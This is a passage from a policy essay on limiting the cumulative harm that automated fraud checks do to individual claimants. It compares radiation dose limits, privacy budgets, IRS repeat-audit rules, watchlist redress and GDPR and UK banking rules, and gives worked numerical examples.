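Radiation protection has used caps of this kind for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits an adult worker to 5 rem a year. A rem is a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent advisory body, recommends a stricter limit of 2 rem a year averaged over five years, with no more than 5 rem in any one year.

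The dose limit is one of three separate principles in ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007): a practice must do more good than harm, operators must reduce exposure as far as is reasonable, and nobody may exceed the limit. ICRP's slides on these recommendations (2021) apply the first two principles to the source of the radiation and the third to the individual. An agency could divide its duties in the same way, so that it would have to justify its fraud checks as a whole, keep reducing false flags, and cap the harm to each claimant.

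The total dose to a group, called the collective dose, is measured in person-rem. Ten workers who receive 1 rem each have a collective dose of 10 person-rem, as do two workers who receive 5 rem each. ICRP recommends collective dose for comparing ways of doing a job, but not for predicting cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Totals of harm scores have a similar limit. If a document demand scores 1 and a closure scores 20, then 100,000 document demands have the same total as 5,000 closures. The agency can use such totals to compare two versions of its software, but not to conclude that the demands will put as many people out of their homes as the closures would.

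Employers sometimes stay within the 5 rem limit by bringing in additional workers to share the radiation dose, according to the NRC. This does not lower the collective dose. A benefit agency could likewise meet its per-person cap by moving checks from people with several flags to people with none, so it should also set a target for the total across everyone.

The United States is debating whether employers should have to reduce doses that are already below the limit. American rules have required them to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" as well as within the limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that duty while keeping the limits, because it thought the duty had no clear stopping point and had led to spending on tiny doses. Consultation ran until 31 August, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. The duty can backfire. Kathryn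 Higley, who heads an American radiation council, told Fortune (2026) that a worker in full protective equipment moves more slowly and may suffer more from heat than from a low dose. But McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, raises the worry that doses could creep up towards the limits. The same could happen with a cap on harm from decisions. An agency with a cap of 20 points and no other duty has no reason to keep a claimant at 2 points rather than 19.

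The NRC's proposed replacement may suit an agency better than a cap alone. Employers would have to take more precautions as a worker's expected annual dose rises, with training above 0.1 rem and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. An earlier NRC paper considered "progressive restrictions" as a worker's cumulative dose increases. Planned guidance would also let an employer reject a safeguard that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids, provided doses stay within the limits. An agency could similarly set a dollar value for each harm point below the cap.

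Another of the proposals would be a poor model for automated decisions. It would let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. The NRC reasons that an annual limit is part of an acceptable lifetime dose, so a worker can safely use any unused part of it later. That reasoning doesn't apply to payment holds, because a claimant who has four holds in one year still can't pay the rent, even after four years without any.

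Some people should have no cap. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) rejects dose limits for patients because they would often do more harm than good. Radiation that treats someone's cancer is for that person's own benefit. The closest automated decision is a bank's hold on a payment that a thief is trying to make from a customer's account. Even if the customer has already reached the cap, the bank should stop the payment and have someone review it quickly.

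The biggest difference is that radiation regulators had a physical quantity to measure, while an agency has to invent one. Two laboratories that read the same worker's badge should get much the same exposure, but two assessors may score the same hold at 2 and at 10. However, ICRP calls the dose it uses for limits only an approximate indicator of risk, since the risk varies with age, sex and population group, and the NRC admits great uncertainty about the effects of low doses. Regulators have therefore run a system of caps for decades without knowing exactly how much harm a given dose does.

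### Privacy budgets

Privacy accounting comes closer to the agency's problem, because it deals with many small uses of one person's data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published result of an analysis would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The privacy loss measures how much the likelihood could differ, and the losses from successive analyses add up. An organisation sets a budget for the total loss and stops analysing the data when the budget is used up.

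The usual method charges everyone the worst-case loss for each analysis. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, keep a separate account for each person instead. If analysis $t$ costs person $i$ a loss of $\rho_t^{(i)}$ and the budget is $B$, the condition after $k$ analyses is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\rho_t^{(i)}\le B\quad\text{for every person } i$$

Anyone whose next loss would break the budget drops out of further analyses, and the analyses continue with everyone else.

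Suppose a platform wants to count how many users took part in each of 100 activities, and each count uses 1 unit of budget only for the users who took part. With a budget of 10 units, worst-case accounting would stop the platform after ten counts. With individual accounts, the platform can run all 100 and leave out only users who have already been counted ten times. A rule that puts the whole system in the top tier because some people suffer badly closely resembles worst-case accounting, and a cap on each person's harm closely resembles an individual account.

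*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the difference between two tools for keeping such accounts. A privacy filter halts the analysis when the budget would run out, while a privacy odometer only reports the loss so far. A filter can also accept or reject each query before it runs, as in *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023). An agency that only publishes yearly counts by person has the equivalent of an odometer, but it needs a filter to protect a claimant whose payment is due tomorrow.

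Limiting cumulative harm differs from limiting privacy loss in two ways. Leaving a person out of a statistical analysis does almost no harm, but leaving a dishonest claimant out of fraud checks would let them commit fraud undetected, so the agency should send the case to a clerk rather than drop it. Privacy loss can also be calculated from a formula before anything is published, while the harm of a hold depends on the claimant's savings and rent, which the agency may not know.

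One of Feldman and Zrnic's warnings applies here too. A person's individual loss depends on their own sensitive data, so the account of that loss can reveal something about that data, just as a shared count of flags can.

### A tier for the agency

Suppose the agency gives a document demand 1 point, a one-month hold 5 and a closure 20, and uses the same scores as the cutoffs between tiers.

| Tier | Harm | What the software may do |
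|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5 | Act alone, while clerks check a sample afterwards |
| Middle | 5 to below 20 | Act at once, but a clerk must review the case within two days |
| High | 20 or more | Nothing until a clerk has judged the case |

The software requires documents at a person's first flag in a year, holds a month's payment at the second and closes the claim at the third. To keep the sums simple, we assume later flags add no points. A person's total is 1 point after one false flag, 6 after two and 26 after three. Applying these totals to the earlier counts of people with one, two and three or more flags gives the following results.

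| Measure | Everyone at 1% | 2% of people at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per false flag | 1.2, low tier | 3.9, low tier |
| Expected false flags per person, with a threshold of 1 | 0.12, no rise | 0.12, no rise |
| Average harm to the worst-hit 1% | 4.5, low tier | 26, high tier |
| People whose third flag would break a cap of 20 | 21 | 1,496 |

The software may act alone in both cases if it is rated by its average false flag, including when it wrongly closes 1,496 claims. The volume rule changes nothing. Under the worst-hit rule, the software may still act alone if errors fall evenly. If they are concentrated, a clerk must judge every flag, even those on the 98,000 people who are rarely flagged. The cap lets the software make the first two decisions about each person and sends the third to a clerk.

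Many schemes rate each action separately, and that alone would help a good deal here. A closure scores 20, so a clerk would have to approve every closure under either pattern. But the software could still demand documents and hold payments without approval. If every flag after the first led to another one-month hold, the worst-hit 1% would average 20.4 points in the concentrated case, slightly more than a closure, even though no single decision scored above 5.

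### How much depends on the scores

The scores are guesses, so the agency should see what happens when it changes them. Let a hold score $h$ and a closure $c$, and keep the tier boundaries at those two values. In the concentrated case, each of the worst-hit 1,000 people has had a demand, a hold and a closure. Their average is $1+h+c$, which is above $c$ whatever the scores. The software therefore always lands in the high tier. When errors fall evenly, the average is

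$$1+0.618h+0.021c$$

With scores of 5 and 20, this is just below $h$, so the tier is low. Cutting the score for a hold to 3, or raising the score for a closure to 50, moves the software to the middle tier.

The choice of share matters about as much. If the agency looks at the worst-hit 0.1% instead of 1%, the even case rises to 10.2 points and moves into the middle tier. If it looks at the worst-hit 10%, the concentrated case falls to 4.6 points and drops to the low tier, because a third of those 10,000 people had no flags. An agency that wanted a lenient rating could get one by choosing the share to suit, without changing any scores, so it should set the share before it sees the results.

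The software's response to each flag makes the biggest difference. In the next table, the scores stay at 1, 5 and 20, and only the consequences change.

| What false flags lead to | Worst-hit 1%, everyone at 1% | Worst-hit 1%, 2% of people at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A demand, then a hold, then a closure | 4.5, low | 26, high |
| A demand, then a hold every time | 4.2, low | 20.4, high |
| At random, 80% demands, 19% holds and 1% closures | 7.1, middle | 11.6, middle |
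| Only demands | 1.6, low | 4.9, low |

The high tier in the first two rows comes from escalation, which means treating someone more harshly because of earlier flags. If the consequence doesn't depend on earlier flags, the two error patterns are in the same tier. This is useful because an agency may find it easier to stop escalating than to find out why the software keeps flagging the same people.

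The last row assumes that the fifth demand for documents does no more harm than the first. If harm instead rose with the square of the number of demands, the figures would be 3.0 and 24.9, and demands alone would put the software in the high tier when errors are concentrated. So the tier is fairly robust to the scores for single decisions but not to assumptions about how harm builds up, which agencies know least about.

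### Would everything end up in the top tier?

A rule that put a system in the top tier as soon as one person exceeded the cap would catch almost every large system, including good ones. With monthly checks and a 1% false-flag rate for everyone, an agency with 5,000 claimants should expect one person to get three or more false flags a year by chance, and an agency with 6.9 million should expect about 1,400. Managers could then no longer use the tier to decide where to send their clerks.

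This has already happened with another kind of rating. Liu and colleagues rate seven example types of AI agent, and four land in the top tier and none in the lowest, because one high score on any dimension is enough for the top tier. They argue that strictness encourages better products in the long run, since developers will add safeguards early. This argument is less convincing for an agency with a fixed number of clerks, where each needless review delays someone else's payment, though it may hold for a company choosing what to build.

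The objection defeats the crude version of the rule but is much weaker against the others. The worst-hit rule uses a share of people, so a larger population does not by itself raise the tier, and in the example the software stayed in the low tier when errors were spread evenly. A cap moves individual cases rather than whole systems. The volume rule is the most vulnerable to the objection, especially if an assessor counts checks instead of expected errors, because any system that checks people monthly would exceed a low threshold.

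### The cost and quality of human review

Suppose a review takes half an hour. If the high tier applied to the whole system, clerks would spend 6,000 hours a year on the 12,000 false flags. With a cap of 20, they would spend about 10 hours if errors fell evenly and about 1,700 if errors were concentrated. Those 1,700 hours cover about 3,400 reviews for 1,496 people, because once a clerk clears someone's third flag, each later one would break the cap again. Real flags on dishonest claimants would add to all three figures. A cap therefore takes more clerk time when errors are more concentrated, which is the problem it is meant to deal with, and the agency can reduce that time by repairing the software.

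The complaint that humans may repeat the software's mistake is harder to answer. Suppose a clerk wrongly upholds one false flag in five. If the reviews are unrelated, the chance that three in a row go wrong for the same person is 0.8%. If every clerk looks at the same late payroll entry, that chance could be as high as 20%. The two dermatologists in the study of commercial AI systems also tended to misjudge the same photographs.

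*From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) lists automation bias, the habit of accepting what software suggests, as one way small errors may accumulate. The paper describes the evidence as early and treats the problem as something for hospitals to monitor. Its proposed measure counts medical encounters, so it would not show whether five bad outcomes happened to five patients or to one.

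Sending a case to a clerk therefore helps little unless the clerk has something new to look at, such as an answer from the employer. Also, clerks who see only people near the cap will know that each person has several earlier flags, even if the agency hides those flags. Mixing in some ordinary cases would weaken this signal but require more reviews.

### Harm from several organisations

A bank that caps its own false flags can't see how often four other banks have falsely flagged the same customer. Radiation regulators face the same problem when workers change employers, and they have practical rules for it. *Determination of prior occupational dose* (eCFR) requires employers to determine the dose each monitored worker has already received in the current year. If records are missing, the employer must assume the worker received the full dose allowed for that period. In an example from NRC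 (1991), a worker joins on 1 July without records for the first two quarters. The employer deducts 1.25 rem for each missing quarter, leaving an allowance of 2.5 rem until the records arrive.

The NRC suggested that when someone has two jobs, each employer keep the worker's dose below half the limit. Japan and some other countries have used a "passport" that goes with the worker and records past doses.

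Splitting the limit works for radiation because an employer can usually divide a dose into smaller amounts, but it works badly for holds and closures. If five banks shared a cap of 20 points, each would have 4, and a clerk would have to approve every one-month hold, even a customer's first. Assuming the worst about missing records has a similar result, since a bank nearly always lacks the other banks' records. A passport is more promising, though it would have the weaknesses of any record that people have to keep themselves.

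Until organisations can share counts safely, a cap can cover only the harm that one organisation does itself. Such a cap is still worth having, because an agency can detect two of its own errors without shared data. It would have applied to every hold on the woman's housing benefit, but it would not have helped Mr M, whose two fraud markers came from different firms.

### Who should answer for the total

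If three organisations each do 7 points of harm to one person, their total of 21 exceeds a cap of 20, even though none of them did anything that would count as serious alone. It seems as unfair to blame the third for exceeding the cap as to let all three off.

Setting a tier doesn't require deciding each organisation's share of the harm. The rule for radiation workers makes the current employer take earlier doses into account, whoever caused them, because that employer can still prevent the next one. Likewise, an organisation that knows about a person's earlier harm can reasonably be required to look more carefully before adding to it, without owing compensation for what others did. The extra burden on the last organisation is one review. Any compensation would still depend on those shares, which no method of tiering can determine.

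This reply depends on the organisation knowing about the earlier harm. If a claimant tells the agency that a bank has frozen her account, the agency has no good excuse for treating its own hold as a minor delay. If nobody tells it, blaming it for the result would be harsh, though it may still be at fault for never asking.

### Keeping tiers by decision and adding a limit

The best arrangement for most agencies is probably to keep rating each kind of decision, as existing rules already require, and to let a person's running total raise the tier but never lower it. If $T(x)$ is the tier for $x$ points of harm, the tier for a decision with score $h$ about person $i$ is

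$$\max\{\,T(h),\;T(H_i+h)\,\}=T(H_i+h)$$

The two sides are equal as long as both use the same boundaries. A legal tier higher than either would still apply.

Suppose the agency scores each of the woman's four interruptions at 5 points per 30 days. The first three lasted 29 days in total and score 4.8 points, so the software could have acted alone up to July. If suspensions usually last about 26 days, the October suspension scores 4.3 points and would also be in the low tier by itself. But it brings her total to 9.2 points, which is in the middle tier, so a clerk would have had to review the case within two days. She would probably have had her money back in a week instead of nearly four, though the rule would not have changed the first three holds.

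A stricter agency might want a clerk to see her case before the payment stopped. With these scores, she would need 20 points for that to happen, or about 120 days without benefit in a year, which seems far too many for someone on a low income. The agency could lower the boundary for the high tier to 8 points. That would send more cases to clerks, and the agency could use last year's record to work out how many before deciding.

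It should also calculate the average for the worst-hit 1% once or twice a year. A high figure would be a reason to find and repair the cause, or to stop escalating, before paying clerks to approve every flag. In the meantime, the cap would protect individual claimants, but only from repeated harm. A single wrongful suspension that leaves a family without money for months needs a high score of its own, which still depends on rating the decision properly.

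## Acting on the count: limits, review and correction

The tier rule just described would have helped the woman with the housing benefit only in October, after three holds. An agency can step in earlier by merging flags that share a cause, warning claimants before it stops a payment, not flagging them again on grounds that a clerk has cleared, and sending the remaining flags to someone who can reverse the decision. If many people still reach the limit, the agency should halt the rule that is flagging them.

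### One claimant's year

Suppose the benefit is due on the 20th of each month, and the software checks earnings that day. In February it holds the woman's payment because of £300 of night pay, which she declared in January but her employer entered a month late. Much the same happens in May and July. In October the employer enters two months of night pay at once, and she sends her payslips late.

The first step is to merge related flags, which leaves one case by October instead of four. When the May flag appears, the software matches its rule, employer and kind of mismatch to those of the February flag and adds it to the existing case. The clerk who opens the case finds the February payslips and the explanation.

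From then on the agency needs separate counts for evidence and harm. Four flags with one cause are worth no more than one flag as evidence that she is hiding income, but the record of harm must still show four interruptions and 55 days without benefit. If the agency merged the harm as well, it could improve its figures without helping anyone. Clerks also need to be able to split a case again, since two flags that look alike may have different causes.

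Next, the agency moves the check from the 20th to the 6th. It tells the claimant about any mismatch at once and stops the payment on the 20th only if nobody has explained it by then. The clerks took 9 days to clear the February flag, 12 in May and 8 in July, so they would finish on 15 February, 18 May and 14 July, and all three payments would go out on time. In October they took 26 days, so she would get that payment on 1 November, 12 days late.

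Giving notice has drawbacks. The software won't pick up a change in earnings between the 6th and the 20th until the following month, and clerks may work more slowly once nobody is going without money while they read the payslips. A bank also can't wait two weeks to act when a thief is emptying an account, but it can hold the suspicious payment and still let wages in and rent out.

The third measure depends on the clerk recording, on 15 February, a reason the software can test for, such as "Night pay, declared in January, entered by the employer in February". "Cleared" is too vague. In May the payroll figure is £240 too high, but her April declaration was £240 above the April payroll, so the software lets the mismatch pass. The same happens in July. The clearance should cover only this rule, this employer and amounts that match the previous month. If payroll were £900 too high and only £240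 matched, the software should still flag the other £660.

In October the employer enters £500, of which £260 is September's night pay and £240 is August's. The software looks back only one month, so it flags the £240. Because a clerk has already cleared a similar flag, the case goes to a caseworker who can see the whole history, with the cause and outcome of each flag. The caseworker finds the £240 in the woman's August declaration, clears the flag on 8 October without her having to send anything, and extends the clearance to two months.

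| Measures in force | Flags | Cases | Days without benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 55 |
| Merging | 4 | 1 | 55 |
| Merging and notice | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Also no repeat of cleared grounds | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Also review by a caseworker | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The caseworker must be able to release the money, correct the file and remove the flag from the data that the software reads. Without that power, a successful complaint may not undo the decision. Lunn (2023) reports in *Banks accused of closing accounts of innocent customers* that the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld a quarter of more than 1,380 complaints about closed current accounts in 2022/23. Customers who won usually got compensation and an apology, but rarely got the account back.

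### Halting a rule

Clearing the woman's flags doesn't repair the payroll comparison for anyone else. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 100,000 people face a 30% false-flag rate each month. After three monthly checks, about 2.7% of them, or 54 people, have had three false flags. If all 100,000 faced the same 1% rate, the expected number would be 0.1. An agency could decide to halt a rule if three people have had three false flags by the end of March. That threshold would almost never halt a sound rule, and it would halt this one long before the total reached 1,496 in December.

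The annual limit has to be higher, because chance alone gives about 21 people three or more flags in a year. Chance would produce 37 or more such people in fewer than one year in a thousand, so 37 would be a reasonable limit for an agency of this size. The agency should count only flags that a clerk or a random review has found to be false, because otherwise a wave of real fraud would also halt the rule.

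The agency can halt a rule by taking away its power to stop payments while letting it go on listing mismatches for clerks. Switching the payroll comparison off entirely would cost about £83,000 a month, since on the earlier figures it prevents £1 million of fraud a year. Before the agency restores a rule's power to stop payments, someone other than the rule's owner should run the repaired version on the cleared cases and check that it no longer flags them. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker similarly want hospitals to spot drift in a system's results early enough to roll it back or retrain it before small failures accumulate.

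### Repeated tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tried since the 1970s to avoid auditing people again on issues it has already cleared. The current procedure, in *4.10.2 Pre-Contact Responsibilities* (2025) of its staff manual, applies if an audit of either of the two preceding years led to little or no change in the tax and the IRS has now selected the same issues again.

Before contacting the taxpayer, the examiner looks up any audit from those two years and the codes for the issues it cleared. If those codes match the new case, the examiner should close it without an audit and record why. If the examiner misses the match and the taxpayer points it out, the examiner postpones the appointment and checks. The taxpayer then gets a letter either closing the case or explaining that the audit will go ahead.

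An earlier, broader version failed. In January 1972 the IRS programmed its computer to leave people off its main selection list for two years after an audit that changed nothing. According to *Repetitive IRS Audits Of Taxpayers Are Justified* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, the IRS dropped this exemption in March 1975 because the public had found out about it and the IRS feared that some people would take advantage of it. Another reason was that the computer was skipping returns with items such as capital gains, which differ every year.

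Staats examined the records of 1,201 people whom the IRS had audited for at least two of three successive tax years. After an audit that changed nothing, 199 of them had another return examined, and 48% of those 199 had their tax changed. In most of those cases, the later audit had covered at least one new issue. When the later audit also changed nothing, it had usually covered the same issues as before. The 48% doesn't apply to everyone the IRS had cleared, because the IRS had a reason for picking the returns it examined later. But the pattern supports clearing a particular issue rather than a person.

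It is harder to say how many people the procedure helps. Staats read 69 letters complaining about repeated audits and estimated that the new rules could have affected the audit history of 32 of the writers. This sample was small and included only people who had complained, and there appears to be no recent figure for how many audits the IRS drops in this way. In 1977 the IRS did not store the issues an audit had covered, so it had to rely on taxpayers to point out repeated audits. Examiners must now enter a code for each issue they clear.

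Some repeat flags come from bad explanations. Among people whom the IRS had audited for deductions the law doesn't allow, about 44% faced questions about the same item in a later audit, even though the IRS had generally explained the problem before they filed the later return. Many did not seem to understand the explanation. Those flags were correct, and a clearer letter might have prevented more of them than any limit on audits.

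The protection also leaves out anyone who files a business or farm schedule, although Staats found that people with businesses had repeated audits more often than others. The procedure is written for field examiners, but about 85% of audits of individuals in the 2021 fiscal year took place by post, according to Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here*. Software opens these postal audits and moves them along, as the IRS's *4.19.13 General Case Development and Resolution* (2026) describes. The IRS was extending the procedure to some postal audits in 1977, but the software should look up the old codes itself, because relying on an examiner to do so is a weak safeguard if software opens the case.

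The IRS can also repeat its checks too rarely. TIGTA, the inspector general for the tax system, found 53,969 postal audits where the taxpayer's next return had the same potential issue and met the criteria for an audit, but the IRS did not examine it. This is a reason for caution about limiting repeat checks in general, but a weaker objection to the procedure for cleared issues, which protects only people whose last audit found little or nothing wrong.

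### A number for misidentified travellers

Travellers who share a name or birth date with someone on the US terrorist watchlist may face extra searches on every trip. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) states in its paperwork for the scheme that US law requires it to offer them a "timely and fair process". *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), by the same congressional audit office, GAO, describes how the scheme works.

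The traveller applies online and sends identity documents. If officials find that the traveller was mistaken for someone on the list, the airport security agency adds the traveller's name to a list of cleared people. DHS may also issue a seven-digit redress number to enter when booking flights. The border agency instead creates an override record when it learns of a false match, so that officers know not to pull the traveller aside in future.

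The override is the better model for a benefit agency because it requires no effort from the person who suffered the error. The redress number protects only travellers who enter it correctly with each booking. Both remedies are narrow, as they should be, and travellers can still be searched at random.

US citizens and residents made about 20,000 applications between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 concerned people who were on the watchlist or whom officials had confused with someone on it.

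| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| No change to their place on the watchlist | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Mistaken for someone on the watchlist | 21 |
| Moved to a less severe part of the watchlist | 9 |

The redress scheme found more people who no longer belonged on the list than people who merely shared a name with someone on it. A redress number would do little for the 88, who needed the list itself corrected.

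GAO expects travellers who use the number correctly to avoid delays from false matches, but it gives no figures for how often they are still stopped. The evidence that the process is slow and hard to finish is better. During the period, nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List, and eight of those cases were still open when it ended. GAO had made 24 recommendations, several of them about setting and monitoring deadlines, and 23 remained open in August 2025. In older figures from DHS (2010), 15,183 of 66,455 applications (23%) were waiting for missing paperwork, and many of those applicants never replied.

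Travellers also find it hard to know whether the remedy has worked. According to HSGAC's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report for a US Senate committee, DHS generally doesn't tell people why officers searched them. Someone with a redress number who is stopped again can't tell a failed correction from a random check. There are security reasons for this secrecy, but a benefit agency has much less excuse for it.

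### How a count can backfire

Online platforms often give an account a strike for each violation and close it after a set number. This makes sense if each strike is separate evidence. Suppose 1% of users break the rules, and each month the software flags half of them and 1% of everyone else. After one flag, the chance that a user has broken the rules is about 34%. After flags in three months running, if the errors are unrelated, it is

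$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5^3}{0.01\times 0.5^3+0.99\times 0.01^3}\approx 0.999$$

If an innocent user posts the same holiday photo three times and the software misreads it each time, the second and third flags add no evidence of guilt. The chance of guilt in such cases stays at about 34%, so a platform that closes these accounts after three strikes will be wrong about two times in three.

The safeguard is to count only violations that a person has confirmed, merge those with one cause, and let old ones expire. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, includes part of this safeguard. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must also consider what share of the user's posts was illegal, how serious the violations were and, where possible, what the user intended. A shop with five illegal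 listings among 10,000 should therefore be treated more leniently than one with five among six. The rule doesn't cover strikes for content that is legal but against a platform's own terms.

Protecting people from repeated checks creates the opposite problem, as the IRS discovered in 1975. A fraudster could get one innocent mismatch cleared and then use the clearance to hide real income. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the clearance narrow and rechecking some cleared cases at random. If it rechecks 10% of them each month, someone who cheats all year has a 72% chance of at least one recheck. An honest claimant would also face about one recheck a year, so the agency should use its own records before asking for documents. Random rechecks also deter people who know about them, so the agency doesn't have to keep the policy secret.

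Reviewers can make the whole system ineffective by approving whatever the software proposes. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they do this, because the software may be right. The agency can check by mixing in cases for which it already knows the answer, such as last year's false flags with the names changed. If reviewers uphold 20 out of 50 known false flags, their true error rate is probably between 28% and 54%, and sending them more cases will achieve little. The agency can also require reviewers to write down what the evidence shows before they see the software's recommendation. Both methods take time away from real cases, so 50 test cases a quarter may be more realistic than 50 a week.

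### Correcting the error at every organisation

When a bank withdraws a fraud marker, a lender that has already refused the customer may still have a copy of it. Article 19 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in its own law, partly addresses this. An organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name those recipients if the person asks.

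To comply, the organisation or whoever runs the database needs a log of searches showing who saw the marker. But they only have to tell those recipients about the correction, and the lender doesn't have to reconsider its refusal. A useful correction would state that the marker was wrong, give the dates on which it was visible, and include a request that each recipient review any decision it made in that period. The customer should also get a copy to show to lenders that don't reply.

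### Proving what one marker cost

Compensation is harder to get, because the customer usually has to show that the marker caused a particular loss. In Financial Ombudsman Service decision DRN-6168203, Mr V learned in September 2025 that Barclays had wrongly filed a Cifas marker against him. Barclays removed it within three weeks and offered £200. He wanted between £1,500 and £3,000, saying he had lost accounts and a mortgage on a property he had made an offer for because of the marker.

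His evidence was weak in places. He said one bank was closing his account, but his credit report showed it still open months later. He also said another bank had turned him down on 15 October, yet he opened an account there two days later. The ombudsman was not persuaded that he had missed out on the mortgage "solely because of the CIFAS marker". He had cancelled the appointment himself when he found out about the marker.

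The finding about the accounts seems right, but the test for the mortgage is hard to pass. Lenders consider income, debts and deposit as well as markers, so few refusals have a single cause. Someone who sensibly decides not to apply while a fraud marker is on file will have no refusal to show.

In Financial Ombudsman Service decision DRN-6003168, the firm Think Money had filed a false marker in 2022 against a Mr L (not the landlord described earlier), who complained in August 2025. He couldn't prove a financial loss, and the evidence suggested that he had a bank account for at least part of the time. The ombudsman still raised the firm's offer from £150 to £250 because discovering the marker was upsetting and alarming. Including the earlier cases, five decisions on wrong or unproven markers led to awards of between nothing and £250. These are too few to establish a typical award, but the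 money was mainly for distress and inconvenience rather than lost loans or homes.

Automated lending could make causation easier to prove. If software refused the application, the lender can delete the marker from a copy of the file and run the software on it again. An approval would be close to direct proof that the marker contributed to the refusal. This test requires the lender to have kept the application and the version of the software it used, and it has little reason to keep them unless an ombudsman or a regulator asks.

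If nobody can rerun the decision, the ombudsman could work with probabilities. Suppose a customer has false markers from two banks and loses £1,000 when a lender refuses a loan. Past applications suggest that the lender refuses similar customers 20% of the time with no marker, 70% with one and 80% with two. Each bank can truthfully argue that its marker raised the chance of refusal only from 70% to 80%. An ombudsman who looked at each bank separately would award 10/80 of the loss, or £125, against each. But the two markers together raised the chance from 20% to 80%, which accounts for 60/80 of the loss, or £750.

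One way to divide the £750 is to average what a marker adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$\frac{(70-20)+(80-70)}{2}=30 \text{ percentage points}$$

Each bank then pays 30/80 of the loss, or £375. Economists call this share the Shapley value. The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but even a rough split would be fairer than letting each bank blame the other. Mr M, whom two firms had marked, could have used such a split to answer the argument that the second marker did him no further harm.

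The customer shouldn't have to wait while the banks argue about how much each owes. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several organisations are involved in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, each is liable for all of it, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. But two banks that filed markers independently may not count as involved in the same processing. In such cases, the ombudsman service would do better to hear the two complaints together.

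### Notice of account closures

New UK rules apply when a bank or other payment provider ends a customer's open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. The provider must give 90 days' notice instead of two months, and its reasons must be specific enough for the customer to understand, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025). The notice must also mention any right to complain to the ombudsman service, as DLA Piper's *Payment services and payment accounts* (2025) sets out. Customers with older contracts don't get these rights, but the UK government expects providers to treat them fairly, according to its *The Payment Services Contract Terminations Amendment Regulations 2024 Policy Note*.

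DLA Piper lists exceptions for money laundering, terrorist funding, immigration and public order, but none for a bank worried only about its reputation. The exception for serious crime originally had a stricter test, but Hogan Lovells' *UK payment services* explains that the Treasury lowered it to "reasonable grounds to suspect" after the industry objected. Serious crime includes fraud, so a bank with enough evidence to file a Cifas marker could probably close the account without waiting 90 days. A customer with a false fraud flag is therefore among the least likely to get the full notice.

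The customer may not get a clear reason either. In *Payment service contract termination rule changes implementation timings and next steps*, HM Treasury promises providers some flexibility if an explanation would conflict with their other legal duties. Banks generally can't warn someone that they have reported a suspicion of money laundering. The best protection in these cases is a quick review by someone outside the team that raised the suspicion, because that person can see evidence that the customer can't. The rules also apply to ending a contract, so they don't prevent a series of short freezes on an account that stays open.

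American customers have less protection. US regulators don't require banks to explain why they closed an account, though they allow it if the bank doesn't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026) argues for such a requirement in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*.

### Appeals against platforms

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to reasons and an appeal when a platform removes their content or suspends their account because of that content. The platform must say whether it used software to reach the decision. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software can't decide an appeal alone. The user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind the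 platform.

These rights depend on what the user posted or supplied, so they would probably not cover a shopper whose account a platform closes over suspicious card payments. Amazon seems to have closed the account of the pilot Rafael Guimaraes for that reason. He also lives in Brazil, where these rights do not apply.

The six-month period can also expire before a user knows how much a strike matters. Suppose a platform removes one post in January, another in April and a third in November, and then closes the account for having three strikes. The user may not have thought the January removal worth appealing. By November, the time for contesting the first two removals may have run out, although the closure depends on them. A platform that counts old strikes towards a closure should let the user contest all of them when it closes the account.
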